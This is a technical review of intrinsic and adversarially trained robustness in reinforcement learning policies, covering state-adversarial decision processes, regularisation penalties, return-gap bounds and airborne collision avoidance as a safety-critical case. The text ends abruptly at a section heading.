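# Intrinsic robustness of reinforcement learning policies and its role in safety-critical use

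## Learned policies, small disturbances and the meaning of intrinsic robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Intrinsic robustness is a policy's ability to keep acting acceptably when sensor readings, actions or the surroundings are slightly disturbed, without training against a specified attacker or an outside safeguard to catch errors.

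A policy that performs well on average is not necessarily robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that a small, bounded change in the observed state, whether from sensor noise or an adversary, can cause a large drop in such a policy's performance. In a video game this only lowers the score, but it may kill people when the policy steers a car or an aircraft, so it matters what kind of robustness the people who approve such systems should require.

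### An aircraft that must turn

When one aircraft must turn to avoid another, engineers call the aircraft under control the ownship and the other the intruder. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that handle these encounters as the last layer of protection against mid-air collisions, after flight planning and air traffic control, and most active in the final minute before a possible impact. The newest family is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, which is also the standard model in reinforcement learning.

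A Markov decision process has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The actions are five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).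 *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that ACAS X assigns a large negative reward to a near mid-air collision and a small negative reward to an advisory, so needless alerts are also penalized.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Its return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by γ per step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

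J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The choice of γ matters for safety. With one step per second, a collision thirty seconds ahead counts at 74% of its full weight if γ = 0.99 but at only about 4% if γ = 0.9, so training with the lower value will hardly favour an early turn.

The Q-function, Qπ(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The best possible Q-function, written Q*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

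Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q* therefore gives an optimal policy, which is to take the action with the highest value in each state. ACAS X works on this principle. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the system generates a Q-value for every possible advisory and selects the advisory with the highest value, and a wrong selection could send the pilot towards the intruder.

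*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports that the designers of ACAS X laid a grid over the state variables and computed these values offline by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Reinforcement learning is used when there is no usable model of the environment or there are too many states for a grid. It trains a neural network to learn the Q-values, or the policy itself, by trial and error. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q-values and chooses the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy that chooses at random among actions, and maximises return plus a bonus for that randomness.

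### Where a disturbance enters

Disturbances can enter the loop of observing and acting at several points. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, groups them by whether they affect the observation, the action or the environment.

An observation disturbance changes the policy's input but not the world itself. Katz and colleagues note that an aircraft's altitude reports arrive in rounded steps, and that the intruder's bearing, which the receiver must estimate from the strength and phase of a radio signal, carries errors that persist from one moment to the next. An action disturbance changes the action after the policy has selected it, as when the pilot reacts late or the aircraft turns at two degrees per second instead of the advised three. An environment disturbance changes how the world responds. Gu and colleagues describe a simulated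 robot whose torso length shifts from 0.3 to 0.5 between training and testing. An aircraft equivalent would be an intruder that manoeuvres more sharply than any in the designers' model. Gu and colleagues' benchmark can also corrupt the rewards, but that matters only while the agent is still learning.

Disturbances also differ in how they arise. Random noise, usually Gaussian or uniform, represents ordinary sensor and hardware error. An adversarial disturbance is the most harmful one within stated limits, and it is useful even where no attacker exists because it shows how badly a policy could perform. A policy can perform well under random noise and badly under an adversarial disturbance of the same size, because noise spread over many inputs seldom hits the most damaging combination. However, damaging combinations may not be rare. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning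 Requires Redefining Robustness*, shows that deep policies have many directions of high sensitivity besides the worst-case ones, and that more natural changes can expose them without access to the policy's internals.

The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" can refer to robustness to any of these disturbances. It often refers to the robust Markov decision process, in which the policy receives the true state but the transition probabilities are the worst in a given set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing that model with robustness to false observations. In practice, a policy that copes with a heavier aircraft may still fail when it receives a wrong bearing reading. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) point out in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* that disturbances of the action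 have had less study.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave observation disturbances their standard model. It adds two things to a Markov decision process. One is an attacker ν, a function from states to states. The other is a disturbance set B(s), which contains every reading the attacker may substitute when the true state is s. Each step then runs as follows:

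1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker picks a reading ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the policy.
3. The policy draws an action a from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The environment moves on from the true state s, according to p(s′|s,a), and pays out the reward for what really happened.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a satellite position reading. A small error in the reading makes the car hit a wall, even though its actual surroundings have not changed. The "attacker" is a mathematical representation of the worst measurement error. An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process, also separates the state from the observation. However, it gives each reading a fixed probability, so it can describe noise but not a worst case.

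Everything depends on B(s). If the attacker may show any reading at all, the problem becomes trivial. The usual choice allows every reading whose components each lie within ε of the truth:

B(s) = { x : ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

Using the same ε for a distance in feet and an angle in degrees makes sense only after rescaling. Some ordinary faults also produce errors larger than any reasonable ε. If a bearing sensor freezes, for instance, its error is small at first but soon exceeds ε as the aircraft move.

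Unlike an image classifier's errors, a policy's errors can build on one another because each one changes the state in which the policy acts next. Suppose a crude policy always turns at 3 degrees per second away from whichever side the intruder appears on, and an attacker can shift the reported bearing by up to 3 degrees. The intruder is one degree to the right of the nose, but the attacker reports it one degree to the left. The policy turns right for a second, which puts the intruder two degrees to the left. The attacker then reports it one degree to the right, and the policy turns left for a second, which puts the intruder one degree to the right again. As this repeats, the ownship weaves but keeps flying straight ahead on average. In a nearly head-on encounter, each turn does little harm by itself because left and right are about equally good, but the sequence ends in a collision.

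The nominal return J(π) is the return with no disturbance. The worst-case return, which Andam and colleagues write J(πʷᶜ), is the return of the same policy under the most harmful attacker. For a fixed policy the worst-case value V of each state obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

V(s) = min over x in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|x) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The false reading x affects only the policy's input, and the transitions still start from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right answer, so on a small problem it is possible to compute how badly a finished policy might do. This is rarely feasible with a large neural network, so researchers either attack the policy, which may miss the worst case, or calculate a bound on the damage, which may overstate it. Finding the best policy against the best attacker is even harder,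 and Zhang and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist.

The gap between J(π) and J(πʷᶜ) is a natural measure of fragility, but it is inadequate on its own. A policy that orders a left turn whatever it observes has no gap under observation disturbances, yet it is useless. Return also combines different harms into one number. For the aircraft, many needless alerts or a few more collisions could cause the same drop in return, and an approval body would want to know which.

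### What "intrinsic" has meant

Intrinsic robustness has no settled definition in reinforcement learning. Authors use the phrase, or similar terms such as "natural" and "inherent" robustness, to mean quite different things.

Liu and colleagues use "natural robustness" to mean whatever robustness a policy has after ordinary training, which has to be measured and may be small. They trained policies with five common algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on five simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim. After training, they disturbed the policies' observations and actions, using simple added offsets and attacks that exploit the network's gradients, and recorded the percentage change in reward. One of their questions was whether any one algorithm is naturally more robust than the rest.

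Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, are concerned with an ideal object, the policy that is optimal under Q*. They suggest that it is inherently robust, because a true state and its disturbed reading typically share the same best action. The readings in B(s) that do share it form what they call the intrinsic state neighbourhood of s:

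B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : argmaxₐ Q*(s′,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a) }

They use "intrinsic" to describe states and attackers, and the optimal policy is provably robust when attackers stay inside B*(s). A trained network only approximates that policy, and it can be fragile even where the optimal policy is robust.

A designer can also build in robustness deliberately without knowing the attacker. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this by distillation, in which a student policy learns to copy a teacher. Their training objective has two terms. One raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the remainder evenly over the other actions, so that none of them is nearly as probable. The other shrinks the gradient of this objective with respect to the input, so that a small change in the input changes the probabilities only slightly.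 They argue that a policy fitted to one attack may fail against another. They add that for a self-driving car, learning from adversarial examples might mean learning from accidents.

Classification theory has its own use of the term, which goes back to *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (different authors from those of the state-adversarial model, despite the names), define it for a class F of classifiers as

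Rob(F) = 1 − inf over f in F of AdvRisk(f)

where AdvRisk(f) is the probability that an input has some point within ε of it that f labels wrongly. This is the best robustness that any classifier in the class could reach. Under one assumption about how the images arise, they calculate that no classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5% or more can keep its accuracy under attack above 75%. The best trained classifiers fall well short of such ceilings, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) contains an argument that the ceilings themselves cannot be understood without the labels of the data. Confusing this meaning with the others would reverse the practical lesson. If the ceiling is low, no training can help, whereas a policy that does badly in the tests of Liu and colleagues may simply need better training.

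### A working definition and a sorting test

For policies, a usable definition of intrinsic robustness is robustness that comes from the policy itself, rather than from fitting it to a specified attacker or adding an outside safeguard. This definition keeps what the reinforcement learning papers' definitions have in common and drops the idea of an upper limit. Measuring intrinsic robustness still requires a specified set of disturbances, because a policy's tolerance depends on the kind and size of the disturbance. Intrinsic robustness also comes in degrees, and a policy may have plenty of it against bearing errors and none against late turns.

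Two questions sort most methods. Does training need a stated disturbance set? Does the protection depend on a component outside the policy?

For a PPO policy trained for return alone, like those in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the answer to both questions is no. Any robustness it shows, however little, is therefore intrinsic.

The method of Zhang and colleagues instead penalises the policy during training for changing its choice of action anywhere in B(s), which someone must define beforehand. This is adversarial training in the broad sense, which covers both families that Andam and colleagues distinguish: methods that train on trajectories corrupted by an attacker, and methods that add a robustness term to the objective. Once trained, the policy still works without outside components.

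The Safety Net that Christensen and colleagues study is a clear example of outside protection. The raw ACAS X tables need hundreds of gigabytes, far more than avionics hardware can hold, so a neural network stores a compressed version. A separate lookup table holds the correct advisory for every grid point where the network errs. In the best configurations, the network alone reproduces at least 97% of the data, and the match over the grid is complete only with the lookup table.

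*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides the field in roughly the same way, into safe reinforcement learning, general-purpose robustness and methods that use attacks. The match is loose because its "safe" category includes both shields that block dangerous actions from outside the policy and safety terms in the training objective, which add no component outside the policy.

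Some methods fall between intrinsic robustness and adversarial training. Qu and colleagues use no attacks in training, but their derivation assumes disturbances no larger than ε. Their method is closer to intrinsic robustness because the training objective does not require a value for ε. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) starts from a trained policy and makes it more robust during operation, using a learned model of the environment to plan against the worst disturbances in a bounded set. No network gets further training, but the method needs a disturbance set at run time and adds a planner to the learned rule. ACAS Xu is also hard to classify. It passes its sensor data through a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, and consults the table for a weighted set of possible states. Someone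 who counts the filter as part of the policy will call the resulting robustness intrinsic. On a stricter definition, the policy is only the rule from observations to actions, and both the filter and the planner are outside components.

### The claim about approval

The claim is that a policy must have intrinsic robustness before anyone approves it for use where failure can kill or cause serious damage. This is stronger than much of what researchers claim. Gu and colleagues call robustness key to deploying reinforcement learning in high-stakes fields, but do not require it to come from the policy itself. Liu and colleagues treat the analysis of robustness as the important prerequisite, and a developer could carry out that analysis, find little robustness, and add a safeguard. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that a model behaves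 stably and robustly across its whole operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is to work. Christensen and colleagues offer a network backed by a lookup table as a way to satisfy the agency. One demonstrably safe enough system with a fragile policy inside it would refute the claim that intrinsic robustness is necessary. It would not refute the separate claim that intrinsic robustness is sufficient for approval, which is much harder to defend. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, treat safety and generalisability as separate requirements from robustness. A policy that turns left whatever it observes would pass any test of robustness to false readings, yet it would fly into half the traffic it meets.

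## What training against an attacker guarantees in theory

Adversarial training methods fall into two families. Attack-driven methods feed the policy false readings from an attacker while it learns. Regularisation-based methods bound how far a disturbance could move the network's output and use those bounds to compute a penalty, which they add to the loss that training minimises. Theorems support both approaches, but for tasks with many steps they guarantee little about any particular trained policy.

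### Taking turns with an attacker

The simplest attack-driven method mixes disturbed readings into the training data. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version for DQN, in which Behzadan and Munir periodically added disturbed states to the stored experience that the network learns from. Zhang and colleagues found that such methods often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

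These early attackers planned each false reading separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that such an attacker may only keep the policy from its best action at that moment, while a stronger one leads it into a bad situation over several steps. The weaving aircraft in the previous section is an example of the stronger attack, since no single false bearing did much harm.

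*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too. Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its action is the false reading x, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the policy becomes part of its environment:

p̂(s′|s,x) = Σₐ π(a|x) p(s′|s,a)

The training method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats four steps:

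1. With the policy fixed, the attacker observes the true state s and proposes a change Δ to the reading. The program clips s + Δ so that it stays inside B(s).
2. The policy acts on the false reading, and PPO updates the attacker to lower the policy's return.
3. With the attacker fixed, the policy gathers new experience under attack.
4. PPO updates the policy to raise its return on that experience.

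In steps 3 and 4 the policy no longer receives the true state, so remembering earlier readings can help it. The ATLA paper illustrates this with a small grid and a policy stored in a table instead of a neural network. An attacker that shifts the reported position by one square repeatedly drives this policy into traps, although it is optimal without disturbance. A controller with eight internal memory states almost eliminates the damage. The paper calls the table policy's failure an intrinsic weakness of the policy rather than of the network, and a smoother network would not fix it.

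Training a second agent takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues reduce it by using the fact that a false reading matters only through the action it causes. Their attacker has a "director" that learns which way to push the policy's choice, and an "actor" that computes the reading in B(s) that pushes it furthest in that direction. In a video game, the director works with at most 18 action probabilities instead of a whole image.

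An attacker that solved its problem exactly would reveal the policy's true worst-case return, but a neural network trained as the attacker may not find the exact solution. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) warn in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that a policy's estimated performance against a learned attacker can therefore be too optimistic.

### Penalties computed from the network

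Regularisation-based training minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_robust

where L_RL is the ordinary loss, L_robust is the penalty and λ sets its weight. To compute the penalty, the program needs to know what the network could output for any reading in B(s). The cheapest way, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose one unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8, and the next layer takes that range as an input. The final ranges contain every possible output, but they are usually too wide, because the method lets all the inputs to a layer take their worst values together even when no single reading could produce them.

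SA-Reg, the state-adversarial regulariser of Zhang and colleagues, penalises any change in the policy's choice:

L_SA = E[ max over x in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|x) ) ]

D measures the difference between two probability distributions over actions. At each state visited in training, the penalty depends on the reading that would most change the policy's choice. When PPO draws actions from a normal distribution, SA-Reg penalises the squared shift of the mean, scaled by the variance. The general form above penalises a swap between two equally good advisories as much as a swap between a safe advisory and a fatal one.

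RADIAL, by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes the consequences into account. For DQN, let a be the action taken and y any other action, and let Q⁻ and Q⁺ be the lowest and highest values that the bounds allow over B(s). The penalty, averaged over experience, is

L_RADIAL = Σ_y Q_diff(y) · Ovl(y)

Q_diff(y) = max( 0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,y) )

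Ovl(y) = max( 0, Q⁺(s,y) − Q⁻(s,a) + ½ Q_diff(y) )

Suppose a strong right turn has a value of −2, which could fall to −5 under disturbance, and a left turn has a value of −8, which could rise to −4. The ranges overlap, so a false reading might make the left turn look better. Q_diff is 6 and Ovl is 4, so the penalty is 24. A weak right turn with a value of −2.5, which could rise to −0.5, has a larger Ovl of 4.75, but its penalty is only about 2.4 because the two right turns are almost equally good.

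The PPO version uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. RADIAL constructs a pessimistic policy that gives each better-than-average action the lowest probability the bounds allow and each worse-than-average action the highest. It then computes the PPO loss for that policy. Without PPO's clipping, Andam and colleagues write the penalty as

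L_RADIAL = −E[ A(s,a) ], with a drawn from πʷᶜ

where πʷᶜ is the policy under worst-case disturbance.

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), the method of Liang and colleagues, accounts for consequences further into the future. In their example, two routes home are equally good without disturbance, but a tiny change of action is fatal on the one that passes close to a bomb and harmless on the other. Similarly, an aircraft policy has room for a later mistake if it turns early, but not if it waits until the last second.

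To capture this, WocaR-RL trains an extra value network, Q_wc, towards the target

r + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′,a′)

A_adv(s′) contains the actions that some reading in B(s′) could make the policy take. The formula resembles the Bellman optimality equation, but with the worst action an attacker can cause in place of the best action available. The penalty is

L_WocaR = −E[ Σₐ π(a|s) Q_wc(s,a) ]

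so training favours actions that remain good even if every later reading is false. The full method adds an SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. Liang and colleagues describe the aim as stronger "intrinsic robustness", meaning robustness of the chosen route as well as of the network. Under this report's definition the result is still adversarial training, because B(s) enters the target.

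### A bound on the damage

Andam and colleagues relate all three penalties to the gap between nominal and worst-case return. Their measure of how far a disturbance changes the policy is the total variation distance:

D_TV(s) = ½ Σₐ | π(a|s) − πʷᶜ(a|s) |

If a policy turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the worst reading changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. For a policy that always picks a single action, the distance is 0 when the action stays the same and 1 when it changes. The bound is

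J(π) − J(πʷᶜ) ≤ [ 2 max|R| / (1−γ)² ] · E[ D_TV(s) ]

where max|R| is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The average runs over the states that the undisturbed policy visits, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

A changed action can lower the return in two ways. It can earn a worse reward immediately, which contributes at most 2 max|R|/(1−γ) times the average distance. It can also take the agent to worse states, which contributes at most 2γ max|R|/(1−γ)² times that distance. The bound is the sum of these two terms.

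Zhang and colleagues published an earlier version in 2020 that left out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the part for immediate rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, their constant is 19,802, and the corrected one is 20,000. Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance at any state with the average, which is closer to what SA-Reg minimises in practice.

Returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200. With a factor of 20,000, the bound reaches 200 when the average distance is 0.01, and it gives no information at or above that distance. For a policy that always picks one advisory, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to an attacker who can change roughly one advisory in a hundred. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the average distance is no more than 0.0005, or one advisory in 2,000.

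In general, the bound becomes useless once the average distance reaches 1 − γ. Setting γ to 0.9 would raise that limit to 0.1, but training would then give almost no weight to a collision thirty seconds ahead.

A better proof could not remove the problem entirely, because small distances can cause large losses when mistakes are irreversible. Consider a task that pays +1 per step until the first wrong action and −1 per step from then on. A policy that makes no mistakes when undisturbed has a return of 100. If false readings give it a 0.1% chance of the wrong action at each step, its return falls by about 18, and the bound on the loss is 20. With a 1% chance, the return falls by about 100, and the bound is 200. In many tasks mistakes do less harm, but the bound is the same because it depends only on the size of the rewards, γ and the distance.

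The penalty can be useful even when the bound is too loose to use. If training lowers the average distance from 0.2 to 0.05, the bound falls from 4,000 to 1,000, but neither figure is informative because the gap cannot exceed 200. The attacker still has fewer chances to change the action, so the real gap may shrink considerably, though only tests can show whether it does.

Developers also usually leave the large constant out of the loss, because it would overwhelm the return, and choose the weight λ by trial and error. The weight matters because a policy that ignores its input has no SA-Reg penalty. In the ATLA paper's experiments, a very large weight sharply reduced the nominal return.

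### Why the penalties work better together

For RADIAL, Andam and colleagues prove a different inequality:

J(π) − J(πʷᶜ) ≤ −[1/(1−γ)] · E[ A(s,a) ] + [ 2γ max|A| / (1−γ)² ] · E[ D_TV(s) ]

with a drawn from πʷᶜ. The advantage term is the RADIAL penalty. It measures how bad the disturbed actions are in the states that the policy normally visits. But a policy that has taken bad actions soon reaches other states, and the distance term, which is the SA-Reg penalty, limits the harm there. Training with RADIAL alone leaves that term uncontrolled.

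If no action in any state has an advantage larger than 0.1 in absolute value, this inequality limits the gap to 2,000 times the average distance, a tenth of the earlier figure. Collision avoidance does not meet that condition, because a wrong turn in the last second greatly changes the return, and one such state is enough to set max|A| for the whole task.

Andam and colleagues give a similar inequality for WocaR-RL, but it is equivalent to the SA-Reg bound. Its WocaR-RL term equals minus the gap, by a standard identity they quote in their appendix, so doubling the SA-Reg bound and subtracting the gap from both sides gives the same inequality.

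Another of their theorems gives a better reason to combine the two penalties. It sets a lower bound on how much one training update improves the worst-case return. The WocaR-RL term raises this bound, and the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed policies reduces it. Learning which actions are safe under attack helps only if the policy still takes them when attacked, and SA-Reg makes that more likely. In Andam and colleagues' experiments, adding SA-Reg improved the returns of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL under attack on all three simulated robots.

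### Tuning the penalty and the attack during training

Instead of fixing λ in advance, Andam and colleagues treat robustness as a constraint. They maximise the nominal return on condition that the gap stays below a tolerance Δ, for example 10% of the current nominal return. Since the gap itself is hard to compute, an upper bound C(π) takes its place. After each batch of experience, the program updates the weight:

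λ ← max( 0, λ + ν( C(π) − Δ ) )

Here ν is a small step size. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. Another version requires that each update not lower the worst-case return.

The tolerance is not strictly guaranteed in practice. To make training workable, Andam and colleagues replace the largest possible reward with the largest one in the current batch, drop the terms for the size of each policy update, and rescale the gradients so that the constraint does not overwhelm the return. They prove a bound on how much dropping those terms can violate the constraint, but the bound contains the same kind of large constant. In their tests, a tolerance of 20% gave more consistent robustness than 10% or 50%.

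Attack strength also has to be chosen carefully, because a policy learns nothing from an attack that is too strong, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and gains little robustness from one that is too weak.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a second paper by the same three authors, handles this by raising ε gradually. Its method, Advis, trains no attacker. It takes the trajectories from ordinary training and reweights each one by how likely the worst-case policy would have been to take the same actions:

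weight = Πₖ πʷᶜ(aₖ|sₖ) / π_old(aₖ|sₖ)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. Long products of this kind are unstable. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the weight is less than 0.00003, and the trajectory practically disappears from the estimate. A small ε early in training keeps the ratios close to 1. Advis also uses short stretches of each trajectory and estimators that vary less.

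Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, adjust the attack to the agent's situation. Their attacker disturbs the motion of simulated robots, not their readings, and receives the reward

r_attacker = −( r + R(s) )

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) grows as the robot approaches a fall, for instance when its torso drops below a set height. The attacker therefore gains less from attacking a robot that is already unstable. This makes learning steadier, but the training attacker no longer represents the worst case. Wu and colleagues accordingly freeze the finished policy and train a new attacker against it for the final test.

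### What the guarantee depends on

Every formula above contains a disturbance set, and the theorems cover only disturbances in that set. If a developer trains an aircraft policy for bearing errors of up to 3 degrees, the theorems do not cover an error of 4 degrees, a frozen sensor or a pilot who turns late.

Disturbed actions need a separate analysis. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider the worst-case change δ to the action, with no component of δ larger than ε. They prove that no policy update lowers the worst-case return for the chosen ε if the calculations are exact. Their practical algorithms replace the exact calculations with neural networks and a fixed weight that trades nominal return against worst-case return.

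The theorems do not help with choosing ε either. A larger ε covers more faults, but it can only lower the worst-case return of a given policy, and training may produce a policy too cautious to be useful. The choice has to be based on data about the sensors and the operational domain.

The result also depends on how well the attacker or the bound approximates the worst case. In the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues show that the attacker settings most damaging to one policy are often ineffective against another, so testing with only a few attackers can overstate robustness. They test each policy against 2,328 attackers, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

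Even a tight bound computed during training applies only to the states the policy encountered in training, so certifying the finished policy is a separate task. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" because such training cannot provide certificates on unseen data.

Intrinsic robustness does not rely on a set chosen for training, so it has no built-in cutoff at ε. Training against one attacker can produce oddly specialised behaviour. Liang and colleagues observed that a simulated walking robot trained against the attacker of Sun and colleagues learned to hop on one leg. They took this as a possible sign of overfitting to that attacker. A robot trained with their own method lowered its body instead. That method also used a stated disturbance set, so the comparison favours a broader kind of adversarial training but does not show that training without a set would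 do better.

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that nobody can test the claim that a policy is "intrinsically robust" unless someone specifies the disturbances. If the claim is that the policy loses at most 10% of its return for any bearing error up to 3 degrees, one successful attack refutes it. This is a good reason to specify a set of disturbances for testing, but it does not show that training must use the same set. A developer can train for return alone and then test the policy against a specified set, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated robots. With either kind of training, the developer still needs evidence from the sensor that real bearing errors stay within 3 degrees.

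## When the best policy is already robust in theory

If small disturbances never change which action is right, the policy with the highest nominal return also has the highest worst-case return, so robustness requires no loss of nominal return. Trained networks still fall short of this ideal, and the condition does not hold in some safety-critical situations.

### A task with no best robust policy

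In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state at once, and it never needs to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither fact survives when an attacker can alter the observations. Their proof uses a task with three states and two actions, which amount to "stay" and "move":

- In state 1, moving leads to state 2 and pays 1. Staying pays nothing.
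- In state 2, staying pays 1. Moving leads to state 3 and pays nothing.
- In state 3, staying pays 1. Moving leads to state 1 and pays nothing.

With γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves state 1 and then stays put has a return of 100 from any start. The attacker may report any state as any other. It reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then stays in state 1 and moves when it is in state 2 or 3, so it never earns any reward.

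A policy that ignores its reading is immune to this attack, but it has to choose which states to do well in:

| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |
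| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues give the values for the coin flip and the two fixed actions, and the other two mixtures follow from the same equations. A policy must always stay, whatever it observes, to secure 100 from state 2, but then it never leaves state 1 and earns nothing there. So no policy is best from all three states, and no deterministic policy can match the coin flip from all three.

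A designer who knows the starting state can still look for the policy with the highest worst-case return from there. From state 1, that return is about 61 for a policy without memory, compared with 100 when there is no attacker. Robustness in this task means giving up some return. Later methods, including the penalties of the previous section, mostly treated robustness and return as competing goals and looked for a balance.

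### When nearby readings share the right action

The attacker in this example can report a state in which the opposite action is right. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the attacker cannot do this.

Their answer uses the intrinsic neighbourhood B*(s), the set of readings in B(s) that have the same best action as the true state. The 2024 paper assumes that B*(s) equals B(s) for every state. In the extended 2025 version, Li and colleagues instead use an intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is the usual state-adversarial model except that the attacker must pick its false reading from B*(s).

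In this model, the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q* has the highest worst-case return from every state. It needs neither randomness nor memory. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Take the ordinary optimal policy π*. Every reading the attacker may show has the same best action as the true state, so π* acts exactly as it would without the attacker. Its worst-case return from s equals its nominal return V*(s).
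2. Take any other policy π′ and the attacker ν that harms it most. In state s the pair chooses actions according to π′(·|ν(s)). That choice depends only on s, so together they behave like some ordinary policy that receives the true state.
3. No ordinary policy has a return above V*(s). The worst-case return of π′ is therefore at most V*(s), which π* achieves.

In the three-state task, the best action is to move in state 1 and to stay in states 2 and 3. An attacker confined to intrinsic neighbourhoods could only swap states 2 and 3, so the ordinary optimal policy would still get 100 from every starting state.

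The published proof is longer because it also describes how one might compute the robust values. It defines an operator T that updates a Q-function as follows:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ min over x in B(s′) of Q( s′, argmax_b Q(x,b) ) ]

The policy chooses the action that looks best at the false reading x, but the value of that action depends on the true next state s′. Within the intrinsic model, Q* solves TQ = Q. Unlike the ordinary Bellman update, T does not always bring two Q-functions closer, so applying it repeatedly may not lead to Q*. Li and colleagues show that in tasks with smoothly changing rewards and transitions, repeated updates end within 2γεL/(1−γ) of Q*, where L bounds how fast values change between states. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 198εL, which is small only if ε or L is very small.

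### Why trained networks are fragile anyway

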